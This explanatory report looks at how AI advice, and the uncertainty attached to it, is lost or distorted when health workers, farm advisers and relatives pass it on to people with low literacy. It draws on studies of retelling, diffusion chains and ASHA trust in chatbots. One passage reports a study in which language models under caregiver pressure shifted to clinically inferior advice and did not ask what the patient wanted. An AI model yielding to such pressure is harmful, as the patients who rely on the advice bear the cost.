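# How AI uncertainty reaches people with low literacy through health workers, farm advisers and other intermediaries

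## What does it mean to receive AI advice through another person?

In relayed use, an intermediary consults an AI model and passes its answer on to an end listener, such as a patient, parent or farmer, who decides what to do. The model is usually a large language model, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Relayed use suits places where many people own no smartphone, read little or speak a language that software handles badly.

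Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* describes one such exchange in Malawi. When her goat stopped eating, Christina Matsenga, a farmer without a smartphone, went to a farmer support agent. The agent photographed the goat, sent the pictures over WhatsApp to a chatbot called Ulangizi and read its recommendations aloud in Chichewa, the local language. Otherwise Matsenga would have had to travel 25 miles to see a government adviser. This relay was close to ideal because she stood next to the agent and heard the answer at once, in her own language. Relaying advice is harder for a worker who reads an answer in the morning and repeats it from memory to a family in the afternoon.

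### What changes when someone stands in between

A person who uses a chatbot alone writes the question, reads the whole answer and can ask again. When advice is relayed, these steps are split between different people. The model receives only the intermediary's question. If a health worker types only that a child has had a fever for two days, the model's answer cannot take into account that the child has hardly passed urine since morning. The end listener hears only the intermediary's version of the answer. She cannot scroll back to the sentence that began with "unless", and she may not know which words came from the model and which from the worker. Her follow-up questions go to the intermediary, who may answer them without consulting the model again.

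Some of the intermediary's changes improve the advice. A health worker who knows the family can see the child, correct a wrong assumption, or leave out a medicine that no nearby shop sells.

Errors can also arise before the intermediary reads the AI's advice. The global health organisation PATH points out in its *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) that community health workers routinely work across several languages and dialects, and that mistakes in translation or speech recognition can change the meaning of a symptom or a piece of advice. Many health workers mix English with a local language, as in "blood pressure low hai", and models trained on standard text do not interpret such phrases reliably.

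The person asking an AI for advice is not always the person whom the answer affects, though developers often assume so. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 450 cases built from clinical guidelines and reference works, in which an adult child asks about an older parent, a parent about a child, or an owner about an animal. A language model played the caregiver for up to five turns, either asking neutral questions or pressing for a clinically inferior option, while the facts about the patient stayed the same. Among cases that a model first answered appropriately, pressure raised the share that ended in inappropriate advice by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points over neutral conversation, depending on the model. For 112 eldercare cases, they also compared conversations where the user was the patient with ones where the user was the adult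 child. Overall, they detected no difference in the effect of pressure, and in the caregiver conversations the models often proceeded without asking what the patient wanted.

In one example from Mishra and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, offered acid-suppressing medicine for an infant's spit-up. The infant did not need it, and the answer also included clinical objections. A parent who repeats the offer at home without the objections makes the medicine sound more strongly endorsed than it was in the answer. This retelling is an inference, since Mishra and colleagues measured only the advice that models gave to simulated caregivers, not how it was passed on.

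### An older idea: intermediated use

Well before chatbots could give medical or farming advice, *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010) described how people in two Bangalore slums who could not read, operate a device or afford one still benefited from technology through others who had the skills. The paper distinguishes three forms of help. In proximate enabling, the helper puts the person's request into the device, for instance by dialling a number. In proximate translation, the helper interprets what the device shows. In surrogate usage, the helper does both.

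Relayed use covers proximate translation and surrogate usage, because in both the listener depends on someone else's account of the output. The agent who photographed Matsenga's goat and read out the reply did both. The material that helpers must relay has changed since 2010. A bus time or a short text message is easy to repeat in full. A language model typically gives several sentences of advice, with some parts firmer than others and exceptions attached, and a slightly different question may produce a different answer.

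### Who the intermediaries are

A community health worker is a local person with brief training who provides basic health services and advice. In India, about a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) do this work. According to Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), the programme recruits women from the villages they serve and trains them for two to four weeks. ASHAs distribute contraceptives and medicines, track the health of mothers and children, and counsel families on everything from nutrition to sterilisation. They cannot order anyone to do anything, so they spend much of their time talking with people.

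Intermediaries vary a good deal in schooling. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) recruited 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan for *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. Of these, 18.1% had degrees, 68.8% had finished their schooling between middle and high school, and 13.1% had finished at middle school or earlier. Their average age was nearly 41, and they had on average almost 15 years in the post. The researcher read the instructions aloud to everyone because literacy differed within the group. Some intermediaries, like some of the people they advise, find the model's text hard to read, though they may know a great deal about illness and the families they serve.

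Having a chatbot available on a health worker's phone does not mean that its advice reaches households. Of the 20 ASHAs whom Sehgal and colleagues interviewed, 19 had heard of ASHA Saheli, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers clinical questions, but none had used it in the past month. One cited her workload and another the cost of mobile data. After trying a practice chatbot, two of the 20 wanted to play its recorded voice to reluctant relatives. The worker would then not need to retell the advice, but she would also lose the chance to adapt it or hold it back. Sehgal and colleagues advise against presenting such audio as approved material for home visits.

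In farming, the equivalent is the extension agent, an adviser usually employed by a government or charity who brings agricultural knowledge to farmers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) gives a ratio of more than 1,000 farmers to each extension worker in many developing regions. Microsoft reports that Opportunity International, the charity that designed Ulangizi, has trained hundreds of farmer support agents in Malawi as intermediaries for farmers without phones. Each agent generally has 150 to 200 farmers and tries to visit them in village groups once a week, according to The Star's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025). The connection is so poor that waiting for replies sometimes takes up most of an hour-long meeting, which leaves little time for a second question. The group also hears a single answer,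 although its members' fields may differ.

Advice can also pass through more than one person. Malawi's government works with lead farmers, whom extension agents train to teach their neighbours. Ragasa's *Modeling the Effectiveness of the Lead Farmer Approach* (2019) explains that lead farmers are volunteers elected by their village, and that each promotes at most three practices. Only 13% of farmers in the national survey had received advice from one in the previous two years. Ragasa's *Selective Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain* follows knowledge from researchers to extension agents, then to lead farmers, and then to other farmers. An AI answer given to an extension agent would be retold twice before it reached those other farmers.

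Relatives are the least prepared intermediaries. A son who looks up his mother's symptoms has no protocol to follow and no supervisor to call. He also has his own preferences about the answer, a situation Mishra and colleagues simulated.

### One message, several kinds of uncertainty

This example and its numbers are invented and are not guidance on treating a fever. A community health worker visits a family with a feverish child and asks an AI model what to do. The model answers that the illness is probably viral, that about 1 in 10 such children has something serious, and that a clinician must see the child today if the child stops drinking. The worker then speaks to the mother, who will sit up with the child that night.

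The claim is the message's assertion or recommendation, in this case that the fever is viral. "Probably" is a hedge, a word that lowers the certainty of a statement. The condition about drinking is a caveat, a limit or condition attached to a claim. Reliability information is a broader term for anything in a message that indicates how far to trust its claim, including its confidence, its source and the quality of its evidence. The message contains several kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses from the listener.

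An AI model uses "probably" to show that its answer may be wrong. The word is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The figure of 1 in 10 might come from thousands of children at village clinics or from forty in a city hospital, and the model's answer doesn't show which. Even if a worker repeated the message word for word, the mother wouldn't learn how strong or weak the evidence is.

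Some uncertainty comes from missing facts about the patient or field. This child either has a serious illness or does not, and the 1 in 10 figure applies to all children who match the facts the worker typed in. Counting the child's breaths or doing a malaria test would place the child in a smaller group, where the figure might be 1 in 50 or 1 in 2. This uncertainty can shrink during the visit if someone knows which fact to look for, and the worker is far better placed to do that than the model.

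Some uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself. Even after a full examination, nobody can tell whether a viral fever will end tomorrow or on the fifth day. Farmers know this problem from the weather, since a crop can still fail after good planting advice if the rains stop early. A listener who hasn't been told about chance can't tell bad luck from bad advice. Daniel Mvalo, a Malawian technology specialist quoted in The Star, says of AI: "If it fails even once, many farmers may never try it again."

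A condition that changes the advice, such as "if it stops drinking", tells the mother what to watch for and what to do when she sees it, without expressing doubt about the diagnosis. It is the most important part of the message to pass on to her, because the worker will have gone home by then.

Health workers can easily confuse how likely an illness is to be viral with how likely it is to be serious. "Probably viral" and "1 in 10 serious" express different doubts, because some viral infections are serious and some bacterial ones are mild. A worker who merges them into "it's only a virus" adds a reassurance that was not in the model's output.

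### Reading, counting and knowing

Low literacy means difficulty with written text, and low numeracy means difficulty with numbers and proportions. A person may have one without the other. A market trader who cannot read a leaflet may still calculate prices and change correctly, while someone who can read "1 in 10" aloud may be unsure whether it is more or less than 1 in 20. Both differ from lack of knowledge. The mother may never have learned what a virus is, however well she reads and calculates, and a farmer with no schooling may know more about her own soil than she could learn from the agent and the model combined.

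In *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), patient navigators, who help people with limited English get medical care, described reading literacy and digital literacy as separate barriers for the Spanish-speaking communities they served. One said that most of his adult clients used flip phones or landlines and felt no need for a smartphone, even when someone gave them one.

Low literacy, difficulty with numbers and unfamiliar vocabulary need different remedies. Speech removes the need to read, and Ulangizi can already reply in audio. But a listener still has to understand the proportion in "1 in 10" and know the word "viral". An intermediary can help with all of these difficulties by choosing other words, though each change of wording may lose some of the meaning.

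### What a retelling could drop

The fever message is three short statements, and it can lose content in at least six ways between the worker's phone and the mother. The table lists what could go missing, not how often people leave it out, which is a question for experiments on retelling.

| What the worker leaves out | What the mother may hear | What she then lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | "It is a virus." | A reason to think again if the child does not improve |
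| The 1 in 10 | "It is probably a virus." | Any idea that the illness could be serious |
| The number, but not the risk | "There is a small chance that it is serious." | The size of the risk, since "small" could also mean 1 in 1,000 |
| The sign to watch for | "Come back if it gets worse." | Knowledge of what "worse" looks like |
| "Today" | "If he stops drinking, take him to the clinic." | The urgency |
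| The source | "I think it is a virus." | The knowledge that the opinion came from a model that never examined the child |

Dropping "probably" is certainty inflation, which means rewording or retelling a claim so that it sounds more certain than it did at the source. Leaving out the sign to watch for is likely to do more harm. The mother can act on "stops drinking" without understanding probability, and it is the only part of the message about when to leave the house.

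The worker may never find out that she left out part of the advice. The model estimates that about nine in ten such children have nothing serious, so a worker who tells every family "it's a virus, give fluids" and stops there will see most of the children recover. Each recovery will seem to confirm that she passed on enough.

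## How much of a speaker's doubt survives retelling?

Experiments on retelling compare people who hear a message directly with people who hear it second-hand. The most detailed are in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (2025), for which the economists Graeber, Noy and Roth tested more than 5,000 Americans. They used spoken economic forecasts rather than medical or farming advice, but they varied the claim and the information about its reliability separately, so they could measure which of the two is lost more in retelling.

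### One forecast, two audiences

In the main experiment, 540 people listened to two forecasts, each about a minute long. One was about house prices in an American city and the other was about a large retailer's revenue. The researchers withheld the names (New York City and Walmart) so that nobody could look up the answer or rely on an existing opinion. Each participant then recorded a voice message passing on each forecast.

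In half of the forecasts, the speaker argued that growth would rise, and in the other half that it would fall. The researchers call this the level, and it corresponds to the claim. They also made each forecast sound reliable or unreliable. For some participants, only the wording differed. The unreliable version used "might" and "possibly" instead of "will" and "certainly", and the speaker ended by professing no confidence instead of high confidence. For other participants, the kind of speaker differed. The reliable one cited long professional experience and market reports, while the unreliable one stumbled over words and had picked up the idea from some men in a bar.

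One reteller in ten could win $20. The closer a retelling came to changing listeners' beliefs by the same amount as the original, the better the chance of winning, so retellers had a financial reason to be faithful. The instructions told them to pass on anything that would matter to how people change their minds.

Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling, and knew which it was. They said what they now expected to happen, what they thought the original speaker had predicted, and how likely that prediction was to be roughly correct.

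Transmission loss is the share of a message's effect on listeners that disappears in the retelling:

transmission loss = 100 × (1 − relayed effect / original effect)

For reliability, the original effect is the gap in perceived reliability between people who directly heard a strong forecast and people who directly heard a weak one. The relayed effect is the same gap among people who heard retellings. A loss of 0% means people who heard retellings could tell strong forecasts from weak ones as well as people who heard the originals, and a loss of 100% means they couldn't tell them apart.

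Changing the claim from a fall to a rise moved beliefs about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) among direct listeners and by 0.88 among those who heard retellings. Changing the reliability from weak to strong moved direct listeners by 1.18 standard deviations and the others by only 0.12. The paper's text gives the losses as 34% for the claim and 91% for reliability, although the rounded effects work out at 36% and 90%. In a version of the paper with the same title, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) say more cautiously that the loss for reliability is over twice that for the claim, and report that it makes listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient.

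The transcripts show part of the reason. Nearly every retelling included the claim, but only about a third mentioned its reliability, counting even a single "might". The average retelling was 114 words, about half the length of the original, but brevity does not explain the omissions, because only a fifth of the retellings of 200 to 300 words clearly mentioned reliability. People who spoke for longer gave more of the arguments, such as the fall in building permits.

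Mentioning reliability was often not enough. Even when all the coders agreed that a retelling had mentioned it, listeners still lost about 70% of the difference between strong and weak forecasts. The originals expressed doubt or confidence in almost every sentence, and one surviving phrase, such as "it's not guaranteed", did not make up for losing the rest. A health worker who says "probably" once in a long explanation may have the same difficulty.

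### Weak claims gain and strong ones lose

In these experiments, weak forecasts came across after retelling as more reliable than they were, and strong forecasts as less reliable, by about the same amount. On average, listeners rated retellings as no less reliable than the originals, even though they knew they were hearing the message second-hand.

A small calculation shows what this does to beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, a message counts for more the more precise it is. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when errors are usually small. If the listener's existing belief has precision p₀ and the message has precision p, the message deserves the weight

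w = p / (p + p₀)

and the listener should move that fraction of the way from the old belief to the new claim.

Suppose a farmer expects a new seed to make no difference to her harvest, and this belief has a precision of 1. One adviser tells her to expect eight extra bags and cites careful field trials, which give the claim a precision of 3. The claim's weight is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so she should expect six extra bags. Another adviser also says eight bags but is repeating a rumour, with a precision of 1/3. This claim's weight is only 0.25, so she should expect two. If she instead hears either claim from a neighbour who doesn't mention where it came from, and she gives it a middling precision of 1, its weight is 0.5. She then expects four extra bags, which is too many if the claim came from the rumour and too few if it came from the trials.

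In the experiment, retelling also weakened the claim itself. If the neighbour's account also shrinks the eight bags by 34%, to about 5.3, a weight of 0.5 leaves the farmer expecting 2.6. That is less than half of the six bags the trials warranted, but roughly what the rumour warranted. Graeber and colleagues found much the same pattern in what listeners expected of house prices and revenue. Direct listeners changed their expectations about twice as much after strong forecasts as after weak ones. Retelling cut the influence of strong forecasts by about half and hardly changed that of weak ones, so the two ended up roughly equal.

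The fever message in the previous section contains a guess at the diagnosis and a firm instruction to see a clinician today if the child stops drinking. If the mother gives both the same weight, she may trust the guess too much and the instruction too little. Trusting the instruction too little could be the more dangerous error, and a study that checked only for exaggerated certainty would miss it.

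### Why the doubt drops out

Retellers seem to have thought reliability mattered almost as much as the claim itself. When Graeber and colleagues asked some of them how much passing on each kind of information would improve their chance of the bonus, the average answers were 71% for the claim and 68% for reliability. Yet in another group, 64% said they had left reliability out.

People also did not find a claim's reliability harder to convey than the claim itself. When the researchers let 97 new participants choose which kind of information would decide their bonus, 62% chose reliability, and on average the group rated it slightly easier to pass on than the claim. Nearly all of them then passed on the kind they had chosen.

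The retellers still remembered which forecasts were strong and which were weak. When they answered questions after recording their messages, they distinguished the two as sharply as people who had just heard the originals.

In another version, evaluators scored each retelling for completeness, and half of the retellers knew that their pay would depend equally on accuracy about the claim and accuracy about reliability. This incentive helped a little, but that half still lost about 65% of the reliability information.

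A reminder at the moment of speaking closed the gap. In this version, before each recording, 244 people had to tick both "level" and "reliability" as things to convey, and a message in large red type on the recording screen repeated the instruction.

| Version of the experiment | Retellings that mention reliability | Claim lost | Reliability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, in words only | About a third | 34% | 91% |
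| Forecasts that include numbers | About half | 13% | 89% |
| Pay for complete retelling | 30–40% | 34% | 70% |
| Equal pay plus on-screen reminders | Nearly 80% | 53% | 39% |

Listeners could now recognise weak forecasts as weak about as well as if they had heard the originals, though strong forecasts still lost some of their strength. But the reminders also seem to have increased the loss of the claim, from about 40% among people with equal pay and no reminders to 53%, possibly because talk of reliability left less room for the forecast. Similarly, an app that prompts a health worker to say how certain the model's prediction is could leave the mother less clear about what to do.

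Numbers didn't solve the problem. For this version the researchers added figures to the forecasts, such as a fall of 8% in which the speaker was either over 90% confident or only 10% confident. More retellers mentioned reliability, but only about a quarter repeated the confidence figure. The figures had also made the originals clearer about reliability, so each omission cost the listener more. (The 13% loss of the claim in this version is a rough estimate with a wide margin of error.)

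Graeber and colleagues draw on memory research for two explanations of why people fail to think of something until asked about it, even though they then remember it perfectly well. The first is that everyday conversation rarely provides a cue. A question brings to mind whatever it asks about, and people seldom ask how sure the other person is. The researchers used a language model to search 1,251 recordings of everyday British conversation and found 70,974 questions, of which 102 explicitly asked about certainty or reliability. Among the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only at second hand, two did so. Less direct cues seem to help. When a question contained a word of doubt or certainty, the answer was 10 percentage points more likely to contain one too.

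The other explanation is interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. "Maybe" and "I'm not sure" could appear in almost any message, while an argument about building permits is specific to one. In the same conversations, phrases about reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning to each other than phrases that made claims were. This evidence is less direct than the reminder experiment because it doesn't show that the similarity makes people forget expressions of doubt.

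If interference does matter, some caveats should survive retelling better than others. "If the child stops drinking" describes a particular event that the mother can picture, so the theory predicts that a worker will recall it more easily than "probably". The forecasts contained no such conditions, so the 91% figure can't be used to estimate how many warning signs a health worker would leave out.

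### What longer chains keep

Advice from lead farmers goes through several retellings. Psychologists study this kind of retelling with diffusion chains, in which each person passes a message to the next.

For *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading press articles for and against triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, then talked about it face to face with the second, who talked to the third, and so on. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the second person and three reached the last, all distorted. Two pieces that people had added along the way also reached the last person.

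The chains also drifted apart. On average, 53% of one chain's content was missing from another at the first step, and 87% by the tenth person. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. Two villages that started from the same AI answer could likewise end up discussing different risks.

People passed on their opinions about the danger better than the facts. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep alarming ones, and those who thought it safer tended to do the opposite. Their listeners' opinions then shifted towards the balance of reassuring and alarming statements they had heard. The link between a reteller's opinion and the slant of the retelling was weak, with a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. Moussaïd and colleagues measured the retellers' opinions after the conversations, so the message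 may also have shaped the opinion. Their most striking result, that views become extreme after 50 retellings, comes from a computer simulation.

In *What People Tell Other People About New Technologies*, Hoeken and Strick (2021) tested more directly how opinions affect retelling. Dutch participants, most of them students, read about a way of making food last longer and wrote down what they would tell a friend. Everyone saw the same risks and benefits, but the method was either irradiation, which people tended to dislike, or high-pressure pasteurisation, which they tended to like. The information came from either the national food safety authority or Nestlé, which people trusted less. Participants' attitude to the technology and trust in the source both influenced what they passed on. By analogy, two health workers who read the same AI answer might give a family different versions of it because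 one trusts AI and the other does not.

Playing the model's own answer to a family after a neighbour has frightened them might correct the details without calming anyone. For *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) set up 14 chains of eight people who passed on written messages about nuclear energy or food additives. The first person in each chain read documents with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. The negative share grew as messages about nuclear energy moved along the chain, but messages about food additives showed no clear trend. At the sixth position, the researchers split each chain. One person saw only the previous message, and another also saw the original documents. Seeing the originals cut the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but the messages these people wrote about nuclear energy were still more negative than those at the start of the chain.

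People who already knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages, though the effect was clear only for food additives. This is mildly encouraging for AI advice relayed by health workers and extension agents, who usually know more about their subject than these participants knew about theirs.

Alarming messages do not always spread best, however. In the network game described in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could send each other signals of safety or danger before a possible disaster. Safety signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the danger was real. A health worker who has seen hundreds of fevers pass may well err toward reassurance too. The chain experiments suggest that her existing beliefs about the danger will influence whether she repeats the reassuring or the alarming half of the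 model's answer.

### Handovers, official reports and interpreters

The closest professional counterpart to relayed use is the hospital handover, in which a doctor going off shift describes patients to the doctor taking over. Graeber and colleagues cite reports that doctors are especially likely to omit how certain a diagnosis is, so their colleagues give tentative diagnoses too much weight and firm ones too little. These reports, which they call anecdotal, don't show how common the problem is, but they match the experiment and involve trained people with strong reasons to be careful.

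Doubt can be lost in written retelling too. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND study of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, which found that several qualifiers disappeared when officials condensed the report into a summary. As the draft moved up the chain of command, readers treated its conclusions as more and more definite. The officials who wrote the summary had the full text in front of them, so forgetting is a less likely cause than the pressure to be brief or the preferences of the people involved.

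Unlike the people in these experiments, medical interpreters typically speak after every sentence or two, while the doctor is still in the room. If people leave out a speaker's doubt because they fail to think of it when they reconstruct a whole message, interpreting one sentence at a time should preserve more of it than summarizing does. The support agent in Malawi who read the chatbot's reply aloud in Chichewa worked much like an interpreter. Even if the agent remembered every English hedge, he or she still had to find a Chichewa phrase of the same strength.

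### From an online panel to a village visit

Retelling damaged information about reliability more than it damaged the claims themselves, and this is the finding most likely to hold in a village. It held with and without numbers and under several kinds of payment, although reminders reversed it. The exact figure of 91% is much less likely to carry over, because a home visit differs from the experiment in ways that could raise or lower the loss.

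About 60% of the participants had a university degree, a far larger share than among the Rajasthan health workers described earlier. Graeber and colleagues compared retellers by their score on a test of reasoning with patterns, not by schooling. Their regression results imply that the lower-scoring half lost 54% of the claim and the higher-scoring half 25%. For reliability, the losses were 92% and 89%. Higher scorers were therefore much better at passing on the forecast, but only slightly better at passing on how far to trust it. This gives little reason to think that choosing better-educated intermediaries would solve the problem, although the test didn't measure schooling or skill in health work.

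Delay probably makes the loss of doubt worse in the field. The retellers spoke within minutes of listening and could still remember how reliable each forecast was. A worker who visits the family hours later may have forgotten this, and a reminder would then come too late. A worker who reads the answer aloud from the screen does not need to remember the reliability or be reminded of it.

Health workers also have different motives from the participants, who were paid to retell the message faithfully and had no stake in house prices. A health worker wants the family to act, to stay calm and to let her in next time, and she may leave out a doubt because she thinks it will put them off. She can also decide to pass on nothing, whereas everyone in the main experiments had to record a message. In *Endogenous Transmission*, a trial run in December 2025, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) let people choose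 whether to record one, to see whether the message's uncertainty affects that choice, but the trial's registry entry gives only the design.

The listeners in the experiment heard recordings of strangers and could judge a forecast only by what they heard. A mother, by contrast, may have known her health worker for 15 years. If the worker doesn't say where the advice came from, the mother will probably trust it as much as she trusts the worker, however uncertain the model was. Her trust could keep sound advice from losing influence, but it would do the same for a bad guess.

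Unlike someone listening to a recording, the mother can ask questions. In principle, this could recover much of the speaker's doubt, since the retellers answered accurately about reliability when the researchers asked. Judging by the British conversations, she is unlikely to ask "how sure are you?" without encouragement, though people in a Rajasthani or Malawian village may have different habits.

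Illness also puts people under stress in a way that an economic forecast does not. According to *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, stress can weaken groups' tendency to magnify a danger as they talk about it. Results from calm volunteers may therefore not predict what a worried household passes on.

Graeber and colleagues measured only one retelling. If a second caused the same proportional loss, about 44% of the claim's original effect would remain (0.66 × 0.66), and less than 1% of the effect of its reliability (0.09 × 0.09). But the rate of loss may not be constant. In the triclosan chains, pieces of information disappeared fastest in the first two steps, and after that each had about a one in five chance of being lost at every step. Studies of farming knowledge in Malawi, where advice passes through several people, are a better guide to longer chains than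 this calculation.

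## What do health workers do with AI advice before they pass it on?

Before a health worker passes on an AI's answer, she decides whether it is right and what to tell the family. The AI's uncertainty can be lost at either step. If she takes an uncertain answer as fact, she has no doubt to pass on, and a reminder like the one in the forecast experiments cannot help. Even if she notices the uncertainty, she may decide that the family is better off not hearing about it.

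Most of the evidence covers only one of these steps. It comes from small groups of ASHAs in the northern Indian states of Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh.

### Whose voice the worker believes

In August 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues showed their 61 ASHAs mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which an ASHA asks a question and a chatbot replies. About half of the replies were wrong. Each woman judged four replies, saying whether she would follow the advice and why, which gave 244 decisions in total. None of the women had used a chatbot built on a language model before.

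The replies came in four versions that differed only in who appeared to endorse the advice. For a question about when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the neutral version gave only the advice that babies should get it at birth, or within the first year if they miss it. The second version added that 84% of ASHAs in the area give it at birth. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA, and the fourth to Health Department guidelines. The researchers had invented these endorsements and told participants so afterwards.

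Some questions, like the one about BCG, had a clear answer in the ASHA training material. In others, the official answer conflicted with village life. For example, a mother wants to give birth in a clinic, but her family resists. The correct reply was that the ASHA should keep counselling for a clinic birth, and the wrong one was that she should stop persuading the family.

Wadhwa and colleagues define over-reliance as the probability that a worker follows advice when it is wrong. Calibrated trust is the difference between two rates:

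calibrated trust = P(follows advice, if correct) − P(follows advice, if wrong)

A worker who accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one scores 100%. A worker who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. A negative score means the worker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

| Who seems to be speaking | Type of case | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Calibrated trust |
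|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Clear | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3% |
| Nobody in particular | Contested | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4% |
| Most ASHAs nearby | Clear | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| Most ASHAs nearby | Contested | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6% |
| A named or local fellow ASHA | Clear | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0% |
| A named or local fellow ASHA | Contested | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2% |
| The Health Department | Clear | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4% |
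| The Health Department | Contested | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8% |

Judging by the percentages, workers followed 34 of the 36 wrong answers that came with a fellow ASHA's story, but only 2 of the 25 that came in the department's voice. Yet when workers compared chatbots in pairs, the storytelling one won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the department's won 11. A developer who relied on these preferences would have chosen the design whose mistakes workers hardly ever caught.

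The interviews suggest why workers accepted some messages and questioned others. One worker said of a friendly reply on a routine matter, "It was just a quick yes." Another, who knew the right answer, said the official style of a message made her check it: "I slowed down and compared. That's how I saw the mistake." A third read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and was confused, but the message added that an ASHA from her own health centre had given the same advice. She agreed, thinking it might be an update she had missed in training.

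Wadhwa and colleagues don't consider this foolish. A fellow ASHA often knows better than the people who wrote a distant protocol which families will agree and which referrals will go through, so trusting her usually works. A chatbot can imitate how she talks, but no colleague will have to answer for its advice the next week.

Each rate in the table is based on 11 to 21 decisions. The difference between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25 is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be. For example, the apparent improvement from 9.1% to 7.1% in the department's version is the difference between one woman out of 11 and one out of 14. Wadhwa and colleagues also conclude that framing had stronger effects in contested cases, but this is less certain because their paper gives identical regression coefficients for the clear and the contested cases.

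It is also easier to say yes to a mock-up than to vaccinate a child. The sample replies in the paper contain no hedges such as "probably", so the study shows how workers respond to a source but not how they respond to hedges.

The rates still show how much a worker's judgement could matter to the people she advises. Suppose that a share *a* of a chatbot's answers is correct, that she follows correct answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *o*, and that she passes on whatever she would follow. The share of wrong advice among what families hear is then

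(1 − a) × o / [a × t + (1 − a) × o]

If 10% of a chatbot's advice is wrong, about 7% of the advice that reaches families would be wrong at the rates for the neutral version, pooled over clear and contested cases. With the fellow ASHA's story, the figure would be 11%, so the workers' judgement would not lower the error rate. With the department's voice, it would be 1%. The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the ones the researchers planted, which contradicted the workers' own training, but a language model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

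### Machines that "can never be wrong"

A health worker can notice that an AI's answer is uncertain only if she thinks AI answers can be uncertain. Two studies from before chatbots reached ASHAs suggest that many ASHAs did not think so.

Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Community Health Worker Perceptions of AI-Enabled mHealth Applications*, interviewed 21 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh about a video of an imaginary phone app that diagnoses pneumonia by filming a child. Although the video mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes, 17 of the 21 said they would trust it, and six said they would believe the app over their own diagnosis.

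Others had more confidence in themselves, but information about doubt could still be lost. Fifteen expected their experience to tell them when the app was wrong, and planned to repeat the test until it gave the diagnosis they believed. Disagreement between an experienced worker and an app is a useful sign that the case is uncertain. If the worker repeats the test until the two agree, the family will hear about the agreement but probably not about the earlier results.

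For a later study, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave 35 workers in the same state a mock-up of an app for detecting jaundice in newborns, with a doll as the patient. Many compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor. "A machine can never be wrong," one said. When the app's output contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they began to doubt their own knowledge.

The app's explanations of its predictions confused some workers further. Coloured patches marked the parts of the photograph that had influenced the prediction, but the workers took them for the parts of the baby that had jaundice. One version of the app gave its confidence in each diagnosis as a percentage. A worker read "95% confidence" as a body temperature, which is plausible in Fahrenheit, until she saw 3% and 2% beside the other diagnoses. The researchers then tried showing the likelier diagnosis as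 a larger picture, and several workers thought the pictures showed children of different ages. The workers had trouble with the idea of a machine having confidence as well as with numbers, though more than 60% of these women had finished high school.

One worker's misunderstanding was helpful. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also means "prophesied", and the worker concluded from it that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. A careful designer would want every user to understand this.

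The interviews for the pneumonia study date from 2020, and neither app was a working product. Ideas about AI may have changed a good deal since then. A chatbot can also write "I am not sure" in ordinary Hindi, a simpler signal than a heat map.

### When the chatbot doesn't know

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial of an even simpler signal, in a WhatsApp chatbot that 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan could use for 107 days between May and August 2024. The chatbot appeared on their phones as ASHA Saheli. None of the ASHAs whom Sehgal's team later interviewed had used it in the month before their interview.

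ASHABot searches a collection of documents that doctors have checked, mainly government training manuals, and uses the language model GPT-4 to word the reply. If the documents contain no answer, the chatbot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs and have 18 months of training. Once at least three midwives agree, the software sends the ASHA their joint answer. If doctors approve it, the answer joins the collection for future use.

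The midwives rarely answered the questions that the chatbot could not, although sending such questions to people who might know is a good way to treat uncertainty in principle. The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them. Only 19 of these received a joint answer from the midwives, after 59 hours on average. By then the ASHA had usually found the answer elsewhere.

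The midwives had several reasons for not answering. They were busy and weren't paid to answer. Some questions were too vague, such as one about the dose of a medicine with no mention of whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and the midwives had no way to ask for more detail. Speech recognition had garbled others. When it turned "BCG" into "BCC", a midwife assumed BCC was a vaccine she hadn't heard of and ignored the question.

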